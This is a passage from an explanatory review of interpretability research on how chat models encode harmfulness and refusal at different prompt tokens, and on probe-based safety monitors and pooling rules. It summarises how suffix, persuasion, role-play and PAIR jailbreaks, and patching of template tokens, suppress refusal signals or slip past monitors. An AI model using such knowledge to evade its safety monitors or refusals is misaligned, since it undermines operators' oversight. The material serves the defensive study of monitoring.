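# Where harm-relevant information sits in a transformer's prompt: the final token or all tokens

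## What is a token position, and why might the last one be enough?

A language model processes a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. A token's position is its place in that sequence. The model computes a series of internal vectors at every position, and researchers can extract information from them, including whether the user is asking for something harmful. A safety monitor that reads these vectors adds little computation, because the model computes them anyway. Its designers must choose which positions to read. Many read only the last one, while others average over the prompt or score every token. The choice affects which harmful requests the monitor catches and how many harmless ones it flags. Engineers who alter the vectors to change a model's behaviour must also choose which positions to use.

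### One prompt through a transformer

Most chat models are decoder-only transformers, networks that predict the next token from the tokens so far. Given the question "How do I kill a process?", which a programmer might ask about a frozen program, the model looks up a starting vector for each token and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state, or residual-stream activation. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) describes a typical mid-sized model as having 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state.

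Every layer adds two things to a hidden state. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the update for the token at position i in this way:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ (next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Attn stands for attention, which brings in information from other positions using weights that the model computes anew for each prompt. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small network that processes each position separately. The list inside the attention term stops at i, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at each position into probabilities for the next token.

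Before a chat model receives the question, software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed format that marks where the user's turn begins and ends. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the template for the Llama 2 chat models puts a start-of-sequence mark and an opening instruction tag before the user's message, and a closing instruction tag after it. An optional system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, goes in front of the message. Without a system prompt, and counting each tag as one token for simplicity, the wrapped question fills ten positions.

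| Position | Token | What its hidden state can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | start mark, opening instruction tag | fixed tokens only |
| 3–5 | How, do, I | the first words of the question |
| 6 | kill | "How do I kill" |
| 7 | a | "How do I kill a" |
| 8 | process | "How do I kill a process" |
| 9 | ? (last instruction token) | the whole question |
| 10 | closing instruction tag (final prompt token) | the whole question and the closing tag |

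The last instruction token is the last token of the user's text, here the question mark. The final prompt token is the last token of the whole formatted prompt, here the closing tag. Tokens that the format adds after the user's text are template tokens. Llama 2's format adds only the closing tag, while Llama 3's adds an end-of-turn mark and then a header that marks the start of the assistant's reply.

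### Two tokens called "last"

In papers on harmful prompts, "last token" can mean the last token of the instruction itself or the last token of the prompt after the model's template is added. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, take their vectors at the last instruction token, but they explain that this corresponds to the "end of instruction" tag, a template token. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, read the "last input token" after wrapping each query in the model's template, so their position is also the end of the formatted prompt. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, define their position as the last of an instruction's T tokens, which could be either position.

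A vector described as coming "from the end of the prompt" can come from several tokens before the last one. Arditi and colleagues searched all the template tokens for the position that gave the most effective vector for controlling refusal. They chose the final prompt token in nine of their 13 models, and the fifth token from the end, which is the end-of-turn mark, in both Llama 3 models.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that the last instruction token mainly reflects whether a request is harmful, while the final prompt token mainly reflects whether the model will refuse it. If they are right, two papers that both use "the last token" may be measuring different things.

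### Probes, directions and scores

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states without changing the model. One of the simplest probes uses a difference-in-means direction, which is the average hidden state for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, at a chosen layer and position. If hidden states had only two numbers, with a harmful average of (3, 1) and a harmless average of (1, 1), the direction would be (2, 0). To score a prompt, the probe multiplies each number in its hidden state by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. The harmful average scores 6 and the harmless average scores 2, so a threshold halfway between them is 4. A new prompt at (2.5, 7) scores 5, so the probe flags it. The second number doesn't affect the score because its average is the same in both groups. Arditi and colleagues computed their directions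 from only 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions.

The same direction can also be used to change the model's behaviour through steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states while the model runs. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction in Gemma 7B, a Google chat model, and asked it for three health benefits of yoga, it refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

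Papers on this topic repeatedly use three measures of a monitor's quality. In an example test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, the monitor flags 80 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones.

- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the monitor flags, here 10%.
- F1 combines missed cases and false alarms in one number: twice the correct flags, divided by twice the correct flags plus the false alarms plus the misses. Here that is 160/190, or 0.84. Many papers multiply it by 100.
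- AUROC is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one; guessing gives 0.5. If two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the harmful prompt wins three of the four possible pairings, and the AUROC is 0.75.

F1 depends heavily on the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts. If the test had 10,000 harmless prompts instead of 100, the same monitor would still have a 10% false-positive rate, but it would raise 1,000 false alarms and its F1 would fall to 0.14. Mohammad and Bayazıt reduce this effect by computing F1 separately for the harmful and harmless classes and averaging the two. AUROC does not depend on the ratio, but an operator still needs another way to choose the threshold.

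### The argument for the end of the prompt

The case for the final prompt token starts from the fact that each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the final one can draw on the whole prompt. But its advantage over the last instruction token is small when it comes to the user's text. Zhao and colleagues point out that both positions can draw on the entire instruction, and that the only difference is that the final one can also draw on the template tokens after it, which are the same for every prompt.

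The final prompt token is also where the model predicts the first word of its answer. Arditi and colleagues use this to estimate quickly whether a model will refuse, before it has written anything. Each model begins its refusals with one of a few stock tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot" in Gemma models, so they add up the probabilities of those tokens at the final position. For Gemma 2B, the estimate separates harmful from harmless instructions, so at least some information about the request must have reached the end of the prompt.

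Zheng and colleagues choose the last input token for the same two reasons, which they call intuitive, and their experiment gives some support. They wrote 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions in pairs that share a verb, such as how to construct a false narrative to deceive others and how to construct a sturdy bridge over a river. The harmful questions average 14.0 tokens and the harmless ones 13.8. In eight chat models of about seven billion parameters, the team took the last input token's hidden state at the top layer and compressed it to two dimensions, where a straight line largely separated the two groups. The verb, the "How to" format and the length can't explain the separation because they match across the two sets, but words such as "deceive" and "crime" could, since they are enough to identify many of the harmful questions.

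Mohammad and Bayazıt go further and argue that attention concentrates the relevant information at the end of the sequence. The architecture allows this but does not require it. A hidden state has a fixed width, so the final prompt token has the same 4,096 numbers per layer whether the prompt is ten tokens long or ten thousand. The model does not need to pack the whole prompt into those numbers, because when it generates the second word of its answer, attention can read the hidden states of "kill" and "process" directly.

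Attention is also selective, because each attention unit divides a fixed total of weight among the positions it can reach. Added text can therefore reduce the share left for the original prompt. Mohammad and Bayazıt tested the effect on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a harmful answer that the model would otherwise refuse, by appending harmless tokens to the end. On Llama 3.1 8B, the F1 of their last-token detector fell gradually, from 86.3 to 85.0 with 50 extra tokens and to 81.5 with 200. The added tokens were not tuned to defeat the detector.

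Training also gives a reason to doubt that the last position is enough, because it shapes the final hidden state to predict the next token. A fact about the request that doesn't affect how the answer opens may be only weakly represented there. The state probably isn't limited to the next token, though. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a hidden state also carries information about tokens further ahead.

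### What earlier positions lack

Earlier positions have a simpler defect, which is that they can't draw on the words that come later. In "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill a person?", the model has processed the same six tokens by the word "kill", so the hidden states there are identical at every layer. A probe at that position must flag both questions or neither, however well it is trained. The hidden states first differ at position 8, and every position from there on can draw on the word that settles the meaning.

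A monitor that scores every token has this problem because it also scores positions where the prompt's meaning is still unclear. Doda (2026) found in *Before the Last Token* that taking the highest score across all token positions flagged too many safe prompts.

Reading the last token does not by itself prevent false alarms from threatening words. Wang and colleagues tested last-token probes on harmless questions with threatening vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process", and report false-positive rates of 40–80%. The last position can draw on the whole prompt, including "Python process". That access is necessary for a correct reading, but it was not enough to prevent these errors.

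### Decodable, concentrated, used

A signal is decodable at a position if a probe trained there can recover it from new prompts. This is a weak condition, and it often holds well before the final token. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) presents heatmaps of the probe score at each token of a prompt. In a prompt about employment scams, the high scores tend to fall on manipulative phrases and scam-related keywords.

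However, a probe may decode something other than harmfulness. Wang and colleagues trained last-token probes to separate one set of harmful prompts from one set of harmless ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 99.5% on held-out prompts from the same sets and 41.7% on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests that the probe had not been trained on. They also rewrote harmful prompts into harmless ones with the same structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe trained on the original AdvBench requests still classified about four in five of the rewrites as malicious. When the researchers asked the model directly whether the AdvBench requests were safe, it classified 99.8% of them correctly, so the probes had learned something other than the harmfulness that the model could recognise. The training data may be partly responsible, because a probe can separate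 the two sets by any difference in style as well as by harmfulness.

A signal is concentrated at a position if a reading there recovers more than readings elsewhere, or loses little by ignoring them. Mohammad and Bayazıt support their argument with such a comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, where F1 was 86.3 at the last token, 80.6 at the first, and between the two for an average over all tokens. The first-token score is suspect because that token can draw only on itself. The score presumably reflects how harmful and harmless prompts in the data tend to begin, or some feature of the set-up that the comparison does not isolate. A randomly chosen direction reached 77.2, so the margin that could reflect real concentration is a few points. Doda reports contrary evidence that probes at the final token missed many jailbreaks, even though probes could often detect signs of unsafe content at earlier tokens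 of the same prompts. The signal may therefore be concentrated at the last token for plain requests but not for disguised ones.

The claim that the model uses a signal at a position is the hardest to establish, because a probe can decode a signal that has no effect on the answer. For example, no later layer takes the hidden state of "kill" after the last layer as input. The model could use it only to predict the token after "kill", which the prompt already supplies. Nothing in that vector can alter the answer, even though a probe might work well on it.

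To show that a model uses information, a researcher has to change its hidden states and observe the output. Testing whether the model uses the information at one position requires changing only that position, as in activation patching, which replaces a hidden state from one run with the corresponding one from another. The best-known steering experiments change many positions at once. Arditi and colleagues add their refusal direction at every token position. Zhao and colleagues extract a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and then add it to all tokens of the instruction. Both experiments give good evidence that the model responds to the direction, but they don't show whether it relies on that direction at the token where the researchers found it.

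## Do the last tokens of a prompt encode harmfulness or refusal?

A safety-trained chat model refuses most plainly harmful requests and answers most harmless ones. Because harmfulness and refusal usually occur together in ordinary data, a probe that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones may have learned to predict either. If a jailbreak gets the model to comply with a harmful request, a harmfulness probe should still flag the prompt, while a probe for upcoming refusals should not. Llama 3 also refuses "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", a harmless question about finance, which a refusal probe can flag when a harmfulness probe does not.

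Zhao and colleagues looked for harmfulness and refusal signals at different tokens in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Their experiments are the main evidence that harmfulness is encoded at the last instruction token and refusal at the final prompt token.

### Refusals without the template tokens

With the template tokens removed, all three models had to start their answers right after the last instruction token, and they refused harmful requests from AdvBench less often.

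| Model | Refusal rate with template tokens | Refusal rate without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

The drop suggests that the models rely partly on the template tokens to refuse. But most refusals remained, even in Llama 3, so the models can also refuse without those tokens.

The size of the drop is hard to interpret. Without a token marking the end of the user's turn, the model may continue the user's text instead of answering it. The team also counted a response as a refusal only if it contained a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot". When they asked Llama 2, without template tokens, for a tutorial on tricking people into doing things they don't want to do, it began an article about magic tricks. That counts as accepting a harmful request, although the reply seems to reflect a misreading of it rather than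 compliance.

### Requests that pull the two signals apart

To find out what each position encodes, the team computed two averages at every layer. One was the mean hidden state of harmful requests that the model refused, and the other was the mean hidden state of harmless requests that it accepted. They scored any new hidden state h by the difference between two cosine similarities:

s(h) = cos(h, mean of refused harmful) − cos(h, mean of accepted harmless)

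Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. If h has a similarity of 0.8 with the refused harmful mean and 0.7 with the accepted harmless mean, s is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. A positive score puts the request in the refused harmful cluster, and a negative score in the accepted harmless one.

A harmful request that the model refuses should score above zero whether the position encodes harmfulness or refusal, so typical requests like this can't show which one the clusters stand for. The model's mistakes are informative because the two hypotheses predict scores of opposite sign for them.

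| Request | Score if the position encodes harmfulness | Score if it encodes refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model accepts it | positive | negative |
| Harmless, but the model refuses it | negative | positive |

In all three models, the average scores mostly followed the harmfulness column at the last instruction token, but followed the refusal column at the final prompt token. Llama 3 and Qwen2 showed the refusal pattern from the early layers on, while Llama 2 showed it only in the later layers.

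The result for harmful requests is weaker than it looks, because the accepted harmful requests differ between the two positions. The refused harmful average comes from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two collections of plainly harmful requests. Under the normal chat template, the models refuse almost everything in both, so the team added Sorry-Bench, a broader collection with 44 categories of harm, to find enough requests that the models accept. Examples were easier to find for the last instruction token, because the models accept more requests when the template tokens are missing. The accepted requests there may therefore resemble the refused ones because they come from the same collections. At the final prompt token, more of the accepted requests must come from Sorry-Bench, and they may differ from the refused ones because of their style or because they are milder.

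The refused harmless requests don't have this weakness. For both tokens, they come from XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming words such as "kill" and "strangle", so a change of dataset can't explain why they switch clusters between the last instruction token and the final prompt token.

Punctuation could also explain the clusters at the last instruction token. A hidden state depends partly on its own token, and the last instruction token varies between requests, while the final prompt token is always the same. The refused XSTest questions that the paper prints end in a question mark, and so, probably, do many of the other XSTest prompts in the harmless average. The harmful requests that the paper prints end in a word or a full stop. The shared question mark could therefore bring the hidden states of the refused questions closer to the harmless average.

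Clustering also does not explain why a refused harmless question is grouped with the harmful ones at the final prompt token. The model may be preparing to refuse, or it may have mistaken the question for a harmful one. To distinguish these explanations, the team had to change the hidden states and observe the effect on the answer.

### Two directions that both cause refusals

At each layer, Zhao and colleagues computed two difference-in-means directions. The harmfulness direction runs from harmless to harmful requests at the last instruction token, and the refusal direction runs from accepted to refused requests at the final prompt token. The harmful requests for both came mainly from the same pool of AdvBench and JailbreakBench requests that the models refuse, so the directions differ mainly in which token's hidden states were used. Whether the names "harmfulness" and "refusal" are justified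 depends on how each direction affects the model's behavior.

On Llama 2, the two directions have an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. For comparison, the hidden states of new requests have an average similarity with the refusal direction of 0.57 when the model refuses them and −0.14 when it accepts them. The two directions are clearly different vectors, but they do not necessarily represent two concepts, because they come from different token positions and a model could represent a single concept along different directions at different tokens.

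Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to harmless requests can make the model refuse them. On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals in up to 94% of cases when added at layer 9, and the refusal direction reached 100% at layer 11. On Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction. One would expect this if a judgement of harm is one input to the decision to refuse and is not always sufficient. But the results would be the same if the harmfulness direction were only a weaker version of the refusal direction, so the team needed a task in which more harmfulness and more refusal lead to different answers.

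### The reply-inversion test

The model's task is to answer a question about the request instead of carrying it out. For a harmless request, the task works as follows.

1. The researchers put the request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, after the words "User wants to". They then add a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
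2. Without steering, the model answers "No", which is correct and is also a typical way to begin a refusal.
3. They add the harmfulness direction. If it makes the model treat the request as harmful, the answer should change to "Certainly".
4. They repeat the test with the refusal direction. If that vector mainly makes the model produce words of refusal, the answer should stay "No".

In an ordinary conversation, a stronger signal of either harm or refusal leads to a refusal. Here, a stronger signal of harm leads to "Certainly" and a stronger signal of refusal leads to "No", so the two vectors should have opposite effects.

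On Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly" for harmless requests, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, where the correct answer is "Certainly", subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Two other wordings of the question, one about wrongdoing and one about ethical standards, gave similar results, as did a test on Llama 3.

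This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because a vector that encoded only a dataset's style or punctuation would be unlikely to change an answer about harm. It supports the claim about the harmfulness direction better than the claim that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement. If the refusal direction both made the request seem more harmful and strongly promoted negative first words, the push towards "No" could hide the change in judgement. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would remove this ambiguity.

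The comparison also varies the tokens the vector is added to. The team added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question but the refusal direction to every input token, because the refusal direction had little effect when added to the instruction tokens alone. They also chose the wording of the question separately for each model, since a small model sometimes ignored the question and answered the original request. This is reasonable if a model can't follow the task, but the results come from wordings that worked and don't show how often a new one would.

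### Neighbouring tokens and kinds of harm

To test whether harmfulness is easier to find at the last instruction token than at nearby tokens, Zhao and colleagues repeated the clustering at each position from two tokens before it to the final prompt token, averaging the scores over layers 9 to 20. The last instruction token was the only position where both kinds of mistake followed the harmfulness pattern in all three models.

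The position is surprisingly narrow, given that a token just before the end of a request can usually draw on nearly all of its meaning, and the first template token can draw on all of it. Punctuation might explain part of this, because the token before a question mark is usually an ordinary word, and the first template token is the same for all prompts. But the reply-inversion test also compared directions taken from each of these positions. On Llama 3 and Qwen2, the direction from the last instruction token was the most effective at changing "No" to "Certainly", which punctuation alone should not produce.

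The harmfulness direction also varies with the kind of harm. The team computed separate directions for the risk categories in CatQA, a set of harmful questions sorted by topic. On Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction. Some of this gap is to be expected if the last instruction token simply retains more about the topic, since requests about hate use different words from requests about political campaigns.

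Steering showed that the differences also affect behaviour. The researchers subtracted a harmfulness direction from requests about hate, harassment and violence in the reply-inversion test, where success meant the model answered "No". Subtracting the category's own direction worked in 100% of cases at its best layer, as did subtracting the direction for adult content. The direction for political campaigning worked in only 32% of cases, and an average over all categories worked in 52%. How well a single harmfulness direction works therefore depends on which harms are included in the average.

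### A monitor at the last instruction token

The team turned the clustering score into a monitor called Latent Guard. It computes the score at the last instruction token in every layer, averages the results and flags the prompt if the average is above zero. The two cluster averages come from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. Latent Guard needs no separate guard model. The team compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a language model that Meta fine-tuned to classify inputs as safe or unsafe.

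The test used five kinds of prompt, selected separately for each chat model. Suffix attacks add an optimised string of tokens after the request, persuasion attacks rewrite the request as a plausible appeal, and wrapped requests sit inside a ready-made jailbreak text, such as a role-play script. The other two kinds are harmless XSTest questions that the model refuses and plain harmful requests from Sorry-Bench that it accepts. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each monitor classified correctly, with Latent Guard before the slash and Llama Guard 3 after it.

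| Kind of prompt | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix attack | 100.0 / 100.0 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100.0 / 97.8 |
| Persuasion attack | 41.6 / 0.0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Wrapped request | 100.0 / 76.0 | 100.0 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Harmless, but refused | 100.0 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |
| Harmful, but accepted | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |

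Latent Guard does better than Llama Guard 3 in 11 of the 15 comparisons and ties in one. Its worst loss is on wrapped requests for Qwen2, where it catches 53.5% and Llama Guard 3 catches 91.4%. Persuasion remains difficult for both monitors, perhaps because persuasive rewriting can turn the harmfulness score negative, which leaves a monitor that relies on that score with nothing to detect. Suffixes and wrappers generally lower the refusal score, but the harmfulness score sometimes stays high.

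The 100% scores on wrapped requests for Llama 2 and Llama 3 don't show that the monitor can tell harmful wrapped requests from harmless ones, because the test has no harmless requests inside the same wrappers. A monitor that flagged every role-play script would also score 100%.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that Latent Guard can fail on prompts unlike its examples. On ToxicChat, a dataset of real conversations between users and AI systems, the Qwen2 version detected 34.0% of unsafe prompts and the Llama 3 version 31.7%, compared with 47.2% for Llama Guard 3. Both versions also classified fewer safe prompts correctly than Llama Guard 3 did. The Llama 2 version detected 72.7% of unsafe prompts but wrongly flagged 64.7% of safe ones.

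That rate casts doubt on a more favourable result for the Llama 2 version. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, it found 82.3% of the sexual content without any examples from that dataset, while the Qwen2 version found 21.5%. The researchers suggest that Llama 2 represents different harms more similarly and so generalises better. But the results cover only unsafe categories, so the higher figure could also reflect a tendency to flag everything. Adding 50 examples of sexual content from the dataset raised the Qwen2 version to 94.1%, again without a figure for false alarms.

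The team also tested whether a model encodes harmfulness separately from refusal by fine-tuning models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness score at the last instruction token hardly changed, so Latent Guard would still flag those requests.

A follow-up experiment complicates the division between the two positions, because the final prompt token retained some trace of whether a request was harmful even when the model was going to accept it. After the same kind of fine-tuning, the team compared the final prompt token in harmless requests and in harmful ones that the model now accepted. The two groups should look alike if that token encodes only whether the model will refuse. But the difference between their averages still worked as a refusal direction, and adding it to harmless requests caused high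 rates of refusal. The researchers call their paper an existence proof that the harmfulness and refusal signals are separable, and they allow that the two could be interleaved.

### Template-anchored safety

If the last instruction token carries harmfulness and the final prompt token carries refusal, the model must pass information from one to the other. Leong, Yin and colleagues studied this transfer in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (2025). They argue that models rely too heavily on the template tokens when deciding whether to refuse, a problem they call template-anchored safety alignment. They tested six chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on harmful and harmless requests of equal token length.

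They first measured attention from the final prompt token, comparing the weights of each attention head (one of the parallel units in a layer's attention) on harmful and harmless requests. Some heads gave clearly more weight to the template tokens when the request was harmful. In one example from Llama 3 8B, a head focused on the word "tea" in a harmless request but on the word "assistant" in the template when the request was harmful.

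Attention weights show where a head reads but not whether the information matters, so the researchers also used activation patching. Each earlier token supplies a value vector, the content that later tokens can take in through attention. The researchers ran a harmful request and replaced its value vectors with those from a harmless request, either at the instruction tokens or at the template tokens before the final one. They measured the effect with a probe on the final prompt token's last hidden state, which separated harmful from harmless requests with an average accuracy of 98.7%. Replacing the vectors at the template tokens in only a few heads moved the probe strongly towards compliance. Replacing them at the instruction tokens had little effect, and for most models a large gap remained even as the researchers patched more heads.

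The instruction may still be important, because the template tokens already contained information from the harmful request, and the team left them unchanged when they patched the instruction tokens. The experiment therefore measures only the direct route from the instruction to the final prompt token. It shows that the final token gets most of its safety-related information from the template tokens before it.

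Leong and colleagues then patched the template tokens while the models wrote their answers to harmful requests. The text of the requests was unchanged, but the models complied about as often as they did under three established jailbreaks, or more often. The effect stood out in Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, against which the jailbreaks had limited success. A model that resists many jailbreak prompts may still depend on information at a few template tokens.

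Both teams find that template tokens matter for refusal, but Leong and colleagues interpret the signal there as harmfulness, while Zhao and colleagues interpret it as refusal. Leong and colleagues probed the last template tokens in Llama 3 8B. When a jailbreak failed, the probe readings were low in the early layers and rose sharply in the middle layers. When a jailbreak succeeded, the readings rose only modestly. The requests were harmful in both cases, but the model refused only when the jailbreak failed. Leong and colleagues trained the probes on harmful requests that the models normally refuse and harmless ones that they accept, so the probes could have learned to detect either harmfulness or refusal. The readings fit refusal at least as well as harmfulness.

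Other studies also suggest that template tokens have a special role. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the signal separating harmful from harmless text is much clearer at assistant-header tokens than at ordinary generated tokens, even when the researchers insert the header partway through an answer. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) shows that the success of attempts to restore a model's safety can also depend on the template. For a Llama 2 model repaired with an existing method, attacks succeeded in 3.1% of cases when the defence used the same template as the attack and in 46.3% when it did not.

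### Later tests and larger models

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest follow-up, covering models with 7 to 14 billion parameters from five families. Chua, Wu and colleagues extracted the harmfulness and refusal directions at the same two positions, using 300 harmful requests from AdvBench and 300 harmless prompts from a chat dataset. They confirm that the directions can be separate, but the separation depends on the layer and the model.

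In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions are most similar around layer 12 and least similar in layers 20 to 28. Zhao and colleagues found that steering the closely related Llama 3 8B worked best at layers 9 and 11. The directions may therefore overlap considerably near the layers where they affect behaviour most, which a single average, such as the 0.1 for Llama 2, would not show. Across model families, Chua and colleagues found the clearest separation in Llama and Gemma and more overlap in Mistral and Qwen. However, they also report a similarity of only 0.05 to 0.17 across most of Qwen's layers, which is inconsistent with their description of Qwen.

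In the same paper, the refusal signal at the final prompt token, a template token, did not always predict whether the model would refuse. The evidence comes from successful jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B, measured at layer 27. A persona attack suppressed the refusal direction but left the harmfulness direction active, as one would expect if the two signals are separate. An attack that disguised the request as a coding task suppressed both. PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request, suppressed the harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and activated the refusal direction at the template token, yet the model complied.

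*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) computes a refusal direction with the method of Arditi and colleagues and projects several groups of prompts onto it at layer 11. Harmless prompts that the model refused overlapped with prompts that it answered. The clustering results of Zhao and colleagues predict instead that refused harmless prompts should resemble refused harmful ones at the final prompt token. The two studies use different prompts and measures, so this tension is not a failed replication, but it does suggest that one refusal direction may not account for every refusal.

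Results from a few released models may also reflect accidents of training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to one-billion-parameter models from 75 pretraining runs, then measured how often each jailbreak prompt got past each model's refusals. Across prompts, these success rates had a correlation of 0.984 between two copies that shared a pretraining run, but 0.811 between models pretrained on the same data with different random seeds. If a model's weaknesses depend this much on its pretraining run, the position of its safety signals might also vary between runs, and testing one released model per family can't rule that out.

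There is little evidence from larger models. Zhao and colleagues warn that their findings may not generalise beyond 7 and 8 billion parameters. Chua and colleagues extended their work to Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, and report that the Llama model's score at each layer closely matches that of the 8B version. That score multiplies the separation of the two directions in the prompt by three other quantities, all of which involve directions taken from the model's answers. Similar scores at both sizes are therefore consistent with a similar separation in the prompt, but they don't measure it separately. The extension also leaves out the most informative tests from the smaller models, which are the clustering of refused harmless requests and the reply-inversion task.

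## How are readings from many tokens turned into one score?

A probe that reads every token of a 1,000-token prompt produces 1,000 scores, but monitoring requires one decision per prompt. A pooling rule turns many scores, or many hidden states, into one score. Reading only the last token is also a pooling rule.

### Six pooling rules

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) defines six rules for turning readings from many tokens into one score. Its probes are meant to detect conversations where a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. In the formulas below, n is the number of tokens, hₜ is the hidden state of token t, and sₜ = w · hₜ + b is that token's score, where w is the probe's direction and b is a constant.

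| Rule | Score of the prompt | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | sₙ | The model has carried the evidence to the last token |
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | Every token is equally informative |
| Maximum | max(s₁, …, sₙ) | One token is enough to make a prompt harmful |
| Softmax-weighted mean | Σ aₜsₜ, with aₜ = exp(sₜ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) | High-scoring tokens deserve more weight |
| Maximum of rolling means | the largest mean of m consecutive scores | Harmful evidence lasts for about m tokens |
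| Attention | Σ aₜ(v · hₜ), with aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σⱼ exp(q · hⱼ) | A probe can learn which tokens matter separately from what they indicate |

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, criticise the assumption that probes should classify statements as true or false from the last token. In "Boston is in the US.", such a probe reads the full stop, although the word "US" already settles whether the statement is true. They argue that nobody knows the right position in advance, so a probe needs a way to find it.

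The mean across tokens suits a property that runs through the whole text. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that high stakes are often such a property, because the label can depend on context from every part of a conversation. The mean is less suited to detecting a single harmful sentence in a long document.

Taking the maximum score across tokens matches a standard assumption in multiple-instance learning, a branch of machine learning in which training labels belong to groups of items. *A Unified Approach to Count-Based Weakly-Supervised Learning* (2023) defines a group's label as the maximum of its items' hidden labels, so one positive item makes the group positive. Here, the prompt is the group and its tokens are the items.

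The softmax-weighted mean lies between the mean and the maximum. Its temperature τ controls how strongly it favours high scores. A very high temperature gives the ordinary mean, and a temperature close to zero gives the maximum.

A rolling mean requires choosing a window length m. McKenzie and colleagues use 40 tokens, while *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) uses 16. With a short window, a single alarming word can raise the score sharply, while a long window can average away a brief harmful passage.

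Attention pooling learns two vectors. The query vector q determines how much weight a token gets, and the value vector v determines what the token contributes to the score. In "How do I kill a process?", the probe could give most of the weight to "process" and a low value to its hidden state, which would lower the score. The softmax rule can't do this, because it gives a token a large weight only if the token has a high score. Attention pooling becomes the mean if q is zero, since all weights are then equal, and the softmax-weighted mean if q equals v/τ. Despite this flexibility, attention pooling did worse than the mean in one set of tests in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026).

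### Averaging states or averaging scores

A mean probe can average the hidden states and score the result, or score each token and average the scores. For a linear probe the two are equal:

w · ((h₁ + … + hₙ)/n) + b = ((w · h₁ + b) + … + (w · hₙ + b)) / n

For example, if the direction is (2, 0), b = 0, and two tokens have hidden states (3, 1) and (1, 5), the token scores are 6 and 2, which average 4. The mean state is (2, 3), which also scores 4. The same holds for any weighted average whose weights add up to one. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) describes attention pooling as a weighted average of hidden states followed by a linear classifier, which is equivalent to the formula in the table, apart from a constant.

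Because of this equality, a probe trained on averaged states can also score individual tokens. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, score every token before averaging, which lets them draw heatmaps of the text.

The equality fails if the probe applies a sigmoid to each token's score before averaging. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), maps a score to a value between 0 and 1. Two tokens with scores 0 and 4 have a mean score of 2, and the sigmoid of 2 is 0.88. Applying the sigmoid first gives 0.50 and 0.98, which average 0.74. This order limits how much one very high score can contribute. Order also matters for probes that contain a small neural network. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) defines one such probe, which passes each token through the network before averaging. Its result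 generally differs from what the network would give for the average state.

### One example, five readings

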